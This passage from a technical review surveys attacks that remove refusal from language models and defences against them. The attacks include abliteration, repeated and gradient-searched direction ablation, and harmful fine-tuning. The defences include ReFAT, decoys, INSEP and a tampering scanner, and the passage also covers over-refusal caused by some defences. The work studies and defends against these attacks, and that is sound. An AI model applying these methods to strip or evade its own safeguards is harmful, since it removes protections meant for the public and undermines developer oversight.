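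Ponkshe and colleagues also ran 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through the models, and measured how much the activations overlapped. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the maths prompts. They take this as evidence against a distinct safety subspace in the activations too.

That result is compatible with all the probe results, because two groups of activations can span the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Overlap measures which directions the activations span, while a probe or a difference in means depends on where each group lies along those directions. For example, the harmful points (3, 2) and (3, −2) span the whole plane, and so do the harmless points (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their overlap is 1, the highest possible, but a threshold of 2 on the first coordinate separates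 them perfectly.

### Easy to break, hard to protect

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues removed weights that a finished model uses when it answers, while Ponkshe and colleagues mostly studied directions in which training changes the weights. Wei and colleagues also use "utility" to mean ability the model already has, and Ponkshe and colleagues use it to mean the maths skill that fine-tuning adds. General ability hardly changed in Ponkshe and colleagues' study. Exam scores for the two smaller Qwen models stayed within about one point under every projection they tried.

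Ponkshe and colleagues say their claims are compatible with edits such as directional ablation, which show that refusal in a particular model is very sensitive to certain directions. They dispute the stronger claim that safety has its own stable subspace, which a defender could edit or guard without affecting anything the model learns later.

An attacker needs only one edit that ends refusal in one fixed model, whereas a defender has to block every change that would weaken refusal and still let useful changes through. Suppose a model refuses when the product of two weights, a × b, exceeds 0.5, and both weights are 1. Setting a to 0 ends refusal, so any removal test would identify a as critical. Freezing a alone doesn't protect refusal, because training can still end it by lowering b to 0.4. Freezing both weights would protect it, but the model could no longer learn a new task that requires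 changing b. Freezing a alone resembles Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment, and the lost ability to learn when both are frozen resembles the trade-off that Ponkshe and colleagues found.

There is also a reason why blocking dangerous directions at the start of training may not be enough. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse fine-tuning that begins perpendicular to the directions on which safety depends. Take a model with two weights, x and y, both starting at 0, where only y affects safety. Let the loss on the new task be x + cxy. Its slope at the start is (1, 0), so training moves x alone. But as x falls to −t after time t, the slope with respect to y becomes −ct, and training pushes y up to about ct²/2. If the harm to safety grows as λy²/2, it is then

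λc²t⁴/8.

The harm starts very small, but each doubling of training time multiplies it by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version in which c measures how strongly the new task's curvature bends training towards the sensitive directions. This result applies only early in training, and only if c is not zero. Their experiments, on two models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, test other parts of the theory. Safety depended on few directions, and the overlap between a weight change and those directions mostly predicted harm after full fine-tuning, but did not clearly predict it after fine-tuning with LoRA.

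Premise 4 therefore holds in the form that the argument for easy removal needs. Refusal and general ability overlap a good deal, but an attacker can find edits that remove much of the refusal with a tolerable loss of ability. These results don't give defenders a comparable linear method. Projections and frozen weights are the obvious candidates, but in these two studies they either failed to protect refusal or reduced the learning of new skills along with the harm.

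Repairing a model's safety behavior after fine-tuning is easier than protecting it beforehand, at least for whoever controls the model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions raised harmful compliance, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 instructions, 50 examples were enough. This is little help once someone else has a copy of an open-weight model.

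Whether safety can be separated from general ability may also depend on how developers train for safety and how researchers look for it. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the weight changes from safety training with the main directions of the model's existing weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 for training with LoRA and generally above 0.4 for training all the weights. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that safety directions become separable when activations are described using the features of a sparse autoencoder, though its proof assumes that each feature represents a single concept.

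In open-weight models, separating safety more cleanly from other abilities would let a developer add safety without disturbing those abilities, but it could also make the safeguard easier to find and remove. Based on their results, Wei and colleagues suggest that developers try to make the weights behind safety harder to isolate.

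## Training refusal to resist linear removal

Premise 5 is that a linear edit removes the directions behind refusal and nothing restores them. This fits the models that Arditi and colleagues edited, whose developers had not trained them to withstand such an edit. Developers who expect a linear edit can try to make the premise false before releasing the weights. Researchers have proposed training the model to refuse without the direction, lengthening its refusals, hiding the direction, making harmful and harmless activations overlap along it, and leaving the model fewer dimensions to work in.

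None of these defences helps if an attacker can get the original weights and edit those instead, as Truong (2026) acknowledges in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*. They can therefore protect a model only if they are applied before its first release.

A fair test lets the attacker compute a new direction from the defended model, because training may have moved the old one. Repeated ablation is harder to withstand. The attacker ablates one direction, measures the activations again with that edit in place, ablates the new difference in means as well, and repeats. Further rounds can help the attacker because later layers may rebuild a difference that the first edit erased.

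### Practising refusal without the direction

Yu, Do and colleagues introduced refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) in 2025. It ablates the refusal direction r̂ during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. The loss on a harmful request is

−log P(refusal, with r̂ ablated from the activations),

so the model can lower it only by refusing in some way that doesn't depend on r̂. In the version tested by Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, the training procedure recomputes one direction per layer every four steps. With a probability of one half, it ablates these directions while the model learns from harmful examples. It never does so for harmless ones. Recomputing matters because a model trained against one fixed direction could simply shift refusal to another, which an attacker would then find.

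Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested a public ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B. When they ablated one re-estimated direction per layer, it gave harmful answers to 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% for the ordinary model. But it answered only 60.4% of the harmless, alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, while the ordinary model answered 94.8%. Repeated ablation raised its rate of harmful answers to as much as 60%. The first round of repeated ablation alone cut its conversation score from 7.37 to 2.46 out of 10, so some of its apparent resistance was broken text.

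The benefit also varies between models. When Muhamed and colleagues trained ReFAT versions of five other models, ablating one direction per layer produced harmful answers to 0% of requests in Yi-1.5 9B but 57.6% in Mistral 7B.

Merchan and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B with a stronger attack that uses gradient descent to search for up to 16 directions at once. Under this attack, the ReFAT version still refused 41% to 76% of harmful requests, depending on the number of directions, compared with 16% to 53% for the original model. Before any attack, the ReFAT version also refused 23.8% of harmless requests, compared with 7.8% for the original.

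They tried to reduce this over-refusal with distillation, which trains the model to match the original chat model's next-token probabilities. In a separate, shorter experiment, distillation lowered refusals of harmless requests from 27.2% to 1.6%, and the model still refused 77.6% of harmful requests after one direction was ablated. However, its MMLU score was 42.2%, compared with 45.9% for the original model.

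DeepRefusal, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2025, also ablates the direction during training, but at random. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *INSEP* that its developers tested it against one form of abliteration on four models. *INSEP*'s own comparison does not include DeepRefusal, so it is unclear how it compares with ReFAT.

### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models to refuse in three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. They used GPT-4o to write responses in this format to 4,289 harmful prompts. For example, the response to a question about faking email addresses describes what email spoofing is before the refusal. The training data also included 5,711 ordinary answers.

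Longer refusals are meant to spread refusal over more directions, which varied openings can also do. The table shows what percentage of 550 harmful questions each model refused.

| Model | Ordinary | Ordinary, ablated | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

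Before any ablation, the new training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. It also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text and made their refusals longer.

Ablation then damaged the defended models more than the ordinary ones. Llama-2's MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and 11% of its responses were no longer coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with general ability, which would make it harder for an attacker to remove refusal without damaging the model. But the judge that measured refusal only labelled answers safe or unsafe, so an incoherent answer could count as a refusal.

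The attack was also fairly weak. It removed one direction, chosen from candidates taken from the prompt's tokens, even though the defended models don't refuse until partway through their answers. The study did not test repeated ablation.

### Aliases and decoys

The next two defences interfere with the attacker's measurement instead of retraining the whole model. Truong replaces the refusal direction r with a random vector a, the alias. If a weight matrix would write the vector y to the residual stream, the edited matrix writes

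y + (r·y)(a − r).

Suppose r = (1, 0, 0), a = (0, 0.3, 0.4) and y = (5, 2, 1). The edited matrix writes (0, 3.5, 3), which has five times the alias a in place of the component along r. Truong then corrects the matrices that read from the stream so that they respond to the alias approximately as they responded to r before.

An attacker who measures the defended model should find a difference in means along the alias, so a single alias would hide very little. Any protection presumably comes from giving different matrices different aliases, which no single direction can capture. Simply rotating the refusal direction, another linear disguise, also failed. When Muhamed and colleagues tried it, ablating the re-estimated direction still produced harmful answers to 68% of requests.

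Truong measures refusal with a score that is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, ablation lowered the score from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it, so the attack still partly succeeded. The defence also cut the model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 56.2% to 33.6%. Llama-3-8B lost much less accuracy, but the defence raised its score after ablation only from 5.7 to 7.8. This is a weak test of the defence, because the undefended Llama kept more than half of its original score of 10.0 after ablation. Truong tried only one kind of attack.

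A decoy leaves the refusal direction in place and adds a larger signal beside it. Muhamed and colleagues take over a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model. Each one reads the refusal coordinate a of the activation and writes an amount proportional to

a² / (1 + e^(−βa))

along a decoy direction perpendicular to refusal, where β is a positive constant. The neuron writes little for harmless requests, where a is small. For harmful ones, the output grows roughly with the square of a, so the decoy can dominate the difference in means.

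They prove a limit on how much of the refusal direction an attacker can then find. Write the difference in means as a decoy part of length D plus everything else, which has length ρ and a component of length ρᵣ along refusal. If D is greater than ρ, the cosine similarity between the attacker's direction and refusal is at most

ρᵣ / (D − ρ).

Suppose harmful requests have an activation of (1, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), with refusal along the first coordinate. The decoy adds 10 to the second coordinate of harmful requests, so the difference in means becomes (1, 10). Its cosine with the refusal direction is 0.10, just below the bound of 1/(10 − 1), or 0.11.

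A small cosine does not guarantee that refusal survives. Ablating the direction of (1, 10) from the harmful activation (1, 10) leaves (0, 0), which erases the refusal coordinate. This happens because the amount subtracted is proportional to the whole activation, which the decoy has made very large. Where the decoy is absent, the same edit turns (1, 0) into about (0.99, −0.10) and leaves refusal almost intact. Whether a decoy works therefore depends on how the whole network responds to the ablation, which the bound does not cover.

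In Llama-3-8B, random decoy directions lowered the rate of harmful answers after ablation only from 85.1% to 72.3%. Muhamed and colleagues therefore simulate the ablation while choosing the decoy directions, and penalise any change it makes to the model's output. With this penalty and three other training terms, the rate fell to 1.8%, compared with 43.2% without the simulated ablation.

The method kept the rate below 10% in six model families and took about two minutes per run on one GPU. For Llama-3-8B, it cost 1.3 points on MMLU and 3.2 points on XSTest. It gave less protection against stronger attacks:

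- Repeated ablation produced harmful answers to as many as 65% of requests, even with a version built to resist several directions. The best of the trained defences in the same test reached 58%.
- An automated search over weight edits reached 18%, compared with 88.7% for the undefended model and 1.3% for the best trained defence that remained coherent.
- Ablating 16 directions at once reached 39% with the simplest decoy, against 4% for one direction.

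A defender can spread the decoy over more directions, but each one is then weaker. If the squared strengths must add up to B², the weakest of k decoys can have a strength of at most B/√k. Protecting against four directions instead of one therefore at least halves the strength of the weakest decoy.

### Making the activations overlap

Brugere and colleagues aim to leave the attacker with no useful difference to measure. INSEP, short for inseparability, is a fine-tuning method that makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference in means. If each request's score is its dot product with that direction, their separability ratio is

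(average harmful score − average harmless score)² / (variance of harmful scores + variance of harmless scores).

If the averages are 7 and 2 and both variances are 1, the ratio is 25/2 = 12.5. Training can lower it to 0.5 by moving the averages to 1 apart or by raising both variances to 25. Shrinking every activation by the same factor doesn't change the ratio, because the factor cancels out.

At each step, the procedure draws a batch of harmful and harmless prompts, finds the subsets that are easiest to tell apart along one chosen axis, and adjusts a small set of added weights to make them harder to separate. It also trains the model to keep its original refusals and ordinary answers, and to refuse even when its answer has already begun with an agreeable phrase. Without this additional training, the simplest way to make the activations overlap might be to stop distinguishing harmful requests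 from harmless ones. The model therefore has to learn a form of refusal that ablating the difference in means doesn't remove.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC along the difference in means fell from 0.997 to 0.488 (close to chance) on new prompts. A linear classifier still separated the two classes along another direction, with an AUROC of 0.999.

Both results are possible because the remaining difference can lie along a direction in which activations hardly vary. Suppose the class averages differ by (0.1, 0.1), and the standard deviation is 0.01 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. Along the difference in means, the averages are only 0.2 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.56. A probe that uses only the first coordinate separates them by 10 standard deviations.

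An attacker could try ablating the better classifier's direction instead. Brugere and colleagues tested this, using a separate classifier to score each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). In the undefended model, ablating the difference in means raised the harm score to 0.540, and ablating the better classifier's direction raised it to 0.395. With INSEP, the scores were 0.032 and 0.036. The better classifier's direction already separates the requests at the first layer of an ordinary model, so it probably reflects their wording and does not control refusal.

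The defence made one of the eight models, Phi-4, refuse 22% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, whereas no undefended model refused more than about 10%. The standard version protects only the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3.2-1B, an attacker who also tried the four tokens before it could raise the harm score to 0.328. Training on all five positions lowered this to 0.133 but took more than three times as many steps. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses gradients to search for directions in the defended model.

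### Fewer dimensions

*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* tries to weaken the linear structure. Its argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For linear functions of limited size on N examples with D dimensions, this complexity is at most proportional to √(D/N), so cutting the dimensions to a quarter halves the upper bound. The paper infers that an attacker would find it harder to estimate an effective direction with fewer dimensions.

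An attention head's queries and keys are the vectors that determine which tokens it reads from. One proposed defence reduces these vectors to 64 or 96 numbers in one head of each attention layer, using a random projection that approximately preserves distances. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to behave like the original and tested it against steering along the refusal direction. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused under this attack.

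| Model | Original | Fine-tuned only | Projected and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3 | 66 | 94 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 41 | 37 | 90 |
| Qwen2 7B | 11 | 14 | 89 |

These gains are large, and Llama-2 is the only model in which fine-tuning alone accounts for much of the gain. But steering still made the projected models refuse 55% to 76% of harmless requests, so they evidently still had a linear refusal signal. The projected models also failed on many tasks that differed from their fine-tuning data, including database queries, conversation summaries and arithmetic word problems. The paper's second defence is meant to lose less information by compressing the activations only once, between two layers.

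The theory doesn't fully explain the results. Projecting one head's queries and keys leaves the residual stream as wide as before. A limit on fitting random labels also has little bearing on a real property such as harmfulness, which a single direction can separate even in two dimensions.

### Seven defences on eight models

Each of these defences did well in its original study, usually against one form of ablation. Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier methods on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion weights, retraining each defence three times per model. The earlier methods were ReFAT, refusal aliases, ART, which also trains refusal to survive ablation, and three more general defences. Representation rerouting changes a model's internal representations of harmful content, latent adversarial training (LAT) trains against disturbances to the activations, and Booster defends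 against harmful fine-tuning. Decoy directions were published too late to include.

The attacks were four kinds of linear weight edit, plus one that starts the model's answer with an agreeable phrase. Brugere and colleagues combined harm with the quality of the model's answers in one score,

(1 − harm) × quality × ability,

where quality is the lowest of three shares: coherent answers, answers that address the question, and harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. Ability is the share of the original MMLU score that the model keeps, up to 1. The table gives averages over the models, except in the last column.

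| Defence | Harm | Combined score, average attack | Combined score, strongest attack | Lowest quality on any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.783 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.170 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.132 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.621 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.103 |
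| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.897 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.928 |

Harm scores alone would be misleading, because the harm classifier counts broken, evasive and indiscriminately refusing models as safe. Refusal aliases have the second-lowest harm but a lower combined score than no defence, because they badly damaged some models. On Gemma 2 2B, their harm score was 0.007, but only 17% of the model's answers addressed the question. LAT reached a harm score of 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B by making it refuse nearly everything, including about 87% of harmless requests. The ART version of the same model often responded to harmful requests by saying it wasn't sure what the user meant but was happy to help.

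MMLU doesn't reliably reveal such failures either, since a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly but be unable to hold a conversation. When Brugere and colleagues trained INSEP without the term that preserves ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-7B's harm scores stayed low and its MMLU score fell from 78% to 68%, but only about 58% of its answers addressed the question.

Without a defence, newer models were not safer. Qwen3-14B, released in 2025, had the lowest combined score of the eight undefended models, 0.068 under its strongest attack. Since its answers were otherwise good, this implies a harm score above 0.9. OLMo-2-13B had the highest combined score, 0.417.

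ReFAT's average harm was higher than with no defence, which is hard to reconcile with its strong results on Llama-3-8B. Brugere and colleagues used its published default settings on every model, and these may not suit some models. Tuning five of the defences, including INSEP, on Qwen2.5-7B improved each one's best score, but INSEP still did better than the other four. INSEP's advantage is large, but its own developers measured it, and their attacks estimated directions mostly from the same public datasets that INSEP trains on. INSEP gave similar protection in a check on Llama-3.2-1B with different prompts. Attacks that use more than the class averages to estimate directions can defeat some defences.

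### Moving the signal without removing it

How an attacker searches for directions can reverse the apparent effect of a defence. Merchan and colleagues showed this with representation matching. Taking their cue from the LEACE theorem, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with a penalty on the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests. If μ is the average at one layer, the penalty is

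average over layers of Σ |μ_harmful − μ_harmless|,

where the sum runs over the entries of the vector. They added distillation so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

They then applied repeated ablation, removing up to 20 directions, and tested the models on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. They counted refusal as suppressed once the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate on harmful requests fell below 30%. The table shows how many directions they had to remove.

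| Model | Layers searched | Untouched | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | First 80% | 4 | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | All | More than 20 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | First 80% | 2 | 1 |

The result in the first row looks successful. Before the attack, the matched Llama refused 95.2% of harmful requests and 3.6% of harmless ones, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. Distillation without matching raised the number of directions only to 5, so matching seems responsible for most of the gain. Matching without distillation withstood all 20, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 7.8% to 13.8%.

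The search in the first row followed Arditi and colleagues in skipping the last fifth of the layers. When Merchan and colleagues included those layers, three directions were enough, and the second and third came from the added layers. The matched model's refusal signal had apparently moved to later layers.

The reversal is smaller than it looks from the counts of 3 and more than 20. With all layers included, the untouched model's measured refusal rate first fell below 30% after two directions were removed, but its confidence interval never fell entirely below 30%. Repeated ablation chooses directions one at a time, so a wider choice can lead to a worse sequence. Still, the untouched model did better over the whole attack. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests averaged 0.229 over the 20 steps, compared with 0.056 for the matched model.

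Matching also didn't consistently help against the gradient search for several directions at once. With four directions, the matched Llama refused 22.2% of harmful requests and the untouched one 31.2%. With one direction, the matched Llama refused 68.0% and the untouched one 53.0%. In Qwen, matching made refusal easier to suppress and raised refusals of harmless requests from 3.2% to 10.4%. Merchan and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

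Linear probes could distinguish harmful from harmless requests with 99.2% accuracy in both the untouched and the matched Llama. The theorem requires the averages to be exactly equal, and the penalty had not made them so. In a test on movie reviews with GPT-2, matching reduced the distance between the average last-layer activations for positive and negative reviews from 11.2 to 2.4, but it lowered the best probe's accuracy only from 84.3% to 81.2%. LEACE lowered that accuracy to 49.5%.

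A model that refuses selectively can't remove the signal everywhere. Suppose it usually begins refusals with "I" and other answers with "Sure". Apart from a final rescaling, the difference between the scores of those two tokens is the dot product of the last activation h with a fixed vector:

score("I") − score("Sure") = (w_I − w_Sure)·h.

If this difference is higher on average for harmful requests, the average activations must differ too. Matching can lower the penalty by delaying the gap between average activations until the last layers, but it can't eliminate the penalty without changing how the model answers. Extended refusals avoid a difference at the first word, but one has to appear later, where the overview ends and the refusal begins.

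By the same reasoning, a defence could realistically succeed while harm stays readable, as long as the model has another route to refusal after the edit or the edit damages the model too much to be useful. INSEP has the best evidence for this so far. Premise 5 is therefore false for some trained models and some linear edits, but no defence here has withstood every search for directions that researchers have tried. Merchan and colleagues point out that even forcing an attacker to find 20 directions adds little work, because anyone who has the weights can run the search with modest compute.

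### Fine-tuning remains

Resistance to linear edits doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues trained each defended version of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful examples for 100 steps. The harm scores afterwards ranged from 0.705 to 0.790, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model, and four of the seven defended models scored worse than the undefended one. INSEP's score was 0.717, although no linear edit in the main comparison had raised it above 0.146. Booster, which was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, reached 0.759.

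These defences prepare the model for the removal of particular directions, or make those directions hard to find. An attacker who fine-tunes the model doesn't need to find a direction, because fine-tuning changes any weights whose adjustment makes harmful answers more probable, including those that give the model a new way to refuse.

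## Who can make the edit, and how defenders use the same structure

Every linear edit described so far requires access to the model's activations or weights. Anyone can get that access with an open-weight model, but customers of a hosted model normally send and receive only text. Whether easy removal matters in practice therefore depends on who holds the weights and who runs the software around the model.

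### Four kinds of access

| Setting | What an outsider can change | Safeguards outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Activations and weights | Only those the user chooses to run |
| Hosted model | The text of the request | Filters, rate limits, monitoring, revocable access |
| Hosted model with customer fine-tuning | Weights, indirectly, through training examples | The same, plus checks on the examples |
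| Stolen weights | Activations and weights | None on the thief's copy |

Brugere and colleagues list input filters, rate limits, monitoring and revocable access as protections that a provider can add to a hosted model. These are separate from the network, so ablating refusal would leave them in place. A filter can block a request before the model reads it, and the provider can close the account of someone who keeps sending such requests. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave these protections out.

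Customer fine-tuning falls between these two cases. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a version of the model on them and hosts it. The customer can't see activations and so can't compute a difference in means, but fine-tuning can remove refusal without that step. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026) a 2023 case in which ten harmful examples and a few dollars of fine-tuning removed the safety behaviour from a hosted commercial model. Providers may have tightened their checks since then. They also run the fine-tuned model themselves, so they can filter its inputs and outputs.

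A thief who copies a hosted model's weights can do everything that someone with an open-weight model can do. The developer's filters run on its own servers, so they don't protect the stolen copy. If the developer relied on those filters and never trained the model's refusal to withstand ablation, refusal could be easier to remove from the stolen model than from an open-weight model that was hardened before release.

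Releasing a model's weights doesn't itself make the model refuse less, but it lets people edit the weights to remove refusals. Hadley's organisation tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on requests for help with terrorism. Anthropic's hosted Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 were the safest. Two models that had been edited to remove refusals complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

Size offers some protection, because a model with trillions of weights won't run on home hardware. Hadley calls this a logistical barrier rather than a safety property, since a company with enough computers can edit such a model and sell access to it. One start-up already does this with a smaller model, GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in August 2026. The start-up launched its edited version late that month, according to *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型*, by the Taiwanese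 outlet 商傳媒 (2026). The edited model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, so the start-up has kept or added some restrictions.

### How common edited models are

Hugging Face, a website where people share models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026). The report also found that abliterated models now outnumber those stripped of safeguards by other methods. Automated tools let people without expertise make the edit, sometimes within minutes.

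Other counts define the models differently, so they don't form a trend:

- Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, used safety-related keywords to find 8,608 repositories of modified models.
- *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) started from a small set of labelled examples and used the links between models and datasets to find over 11,000 uncensored models.
- Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags that mark them as stripped of safeguards.

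The number of repositories is also a poor measure of how many people use the edited models. One model can appear in several repositories in different file formats, and nobody can count the users of a model that runs offline. Some people use these models for legitimate work, such as security research or simulating attacks for the police.

The edits usually work. Sokhansanj found that unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, while *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* reports 74–80% for modified models.

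### Safeguards for open weights

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) largely agrees with Brugere and colleagues about access. Monitoring, classifiers and user bans require control over access, and anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of hosted models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Refusals barely affected its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but repeating the request a few times was enough to overcome this without editing the weights.

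Z.ai, for example, first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with these partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This gave defenders a short head start but could not restrict the model after release. When Anthropic staff later tested the released model, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards, but Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells a competing hosted model.

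Governments and hosting platforms have few rules for such releases. In August 2026, the US government introduced a voluntary framework for safety checks before models are released, but 商傳媒 reports that it does not cover open models and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It removed one edited GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found similar models still available, including others from the same uploader. The policy is hard to apply because a model without refusal isn't necessarily designed for attacks. Arditi, whose research made the edit well known, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about these models.

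Hadley proposes that developers try to remove the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results. He knows of no major open-weight release for which the developer has done this. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, he thinks the proportionate response may be a controlled release or no release at all.

Developers could also make safety depend less on refusal by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. An edit can make a model willing to answer, but it can't supply knowledge the model never had. According to WYSU, early research suggests that filtering out content about making biological weapons can reduce how often a model gives information that could be used for harm.

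Without such filtering, a model keeps its hazardous knowledge after its refusals are removed. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology. Larger models scored higher, and removing their safeguards did not remove this knowledge, so a larger model can reveal more hazardous information once it stops refusing.

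Filtering training data is harder when the model needs the dangerous knowledge to be useful. For example, a model that can find software flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit. Hadley similarly argues that a model that reasons like a trained chemist will also understand explosives. An attacker could also supply the missing documents in a prompt or train the model on them, although this takes more knowledge and effort than ablating a direction.

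### Scanning for altered safety training

A company that downloads an open-weight model may want to know whether someone has tampered with it. Testing it with harmful requests takes time and can miss some kinds of harm. Glen Messenger of Google Cloud built a scanner that looks for the linear structure of safety training instead, and describes it in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*.

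The scanner runs 16 matched pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests that the model should refuse. It computes the difference in mean activations at the last token and projects the activations onto that direction. It measures separation with the d′ that Cao and colleagues used, which is the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores in standard deviations. The scanner picks the layer with the largest separation and passes the model if that separation is above 3.5. If it is below 2, the scanner reports that it has detected no safety training. An optional second check compares the model with a trusted copy of the original, and requires a cosine similarity above 0.8 between their directions and a change in separation of less than 20%.

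Messenger tested 14 model configurations with 1 to 9 billion weights. The table shows harmful-content results for six of them, including an example of each of the four kinds of modification Messenger describes. The last column is based on only 20 harmful requests and seems to count a partial answer as half.

| Model | Modification | Separation | Cosine with original direction | Harmful compliance |
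|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 5.67 | 1.00 | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | None | 4.66 | 1.00 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | No safety training | 0.69 | – | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ablated, separation reduced | 3.33 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | Ablated, separation kept | 4.54 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuned to comply | 5.45 | Largely preserved | 97% |

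To test the thresholds, Messenger left out one model at a time, set the thresholds from the other 13 and classified the missing one. This gave the expected label for 10 of the 14 models. Two of the four errors are arguably faults in the labels. For example, the scanner rejected the official chat version of Mistral 7B, but that model complied with 95% of the harmful requests. The other two errors, on the ablated Gemma and the fine-tuned Llama, are real misses.

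The second check is meant to catch the ablated Gemma, but it barely does, if at all. Similarity to the original fell to 0.70 at some layers. At the layer where the original model's separation was largest, though, similarity was 0.83 and separation had fallen by about 15%, both within the limits. The two ablated models differ because their creators used different procedures, though both call the result "abliterated".

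Neither check detects the fine-tuned Llama. Its separation was at least 4.01 at every layer scanned, and its direction stayed close to the original. Messenger suggests that the fine-tuning changed how the model turns its internal state into words, but the model's creators have not published their procedure. Such a change would fit the evidence that models can recognise harm and still not refuse.

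Messenger's results show that removing safety training through fine-tuning or abliteration doesn't always collapse the structure. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026), the earlier post that launched the scanner, had stated that it does. Across the 14 models, lower separation was associated with higher compliance (correlation −0.546), but the rank correlation was weaker (−0.423) and not statistically significant.

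The separation scores are also uncertain. For 26 of the 42 combinations of model and concept, the 95% confidence interval crossed the passing threshold of 3.5. The scores are biased upwards too, because the scanner measures separation on the prompts it used to find the direction. Suppose activations varied equally and independently along 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful and harmless prompts did not differ at all. With 16 prompts of each kind, chance alone would put the two averages about

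√(100 × 2/16) ≈ 3.5

standard deviations apart, which is enough to reach the passing threshold. The low scores of the base models suggest that the bias is smaller in practice, probably because most of the variation lies along fewer directions. Testing each direction on new prompts would remove this bias.

A model with low separation may still represent harm. The base model's separation of 0.69 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69 if both sets of scores form bell curves of equal width, whereas Tsatsos's trained probes reached about 0.9 on other base models. Different prompts may explain some of the gap, but a trained probe can also give less weight to noisy directions, which a difference in means can't do.

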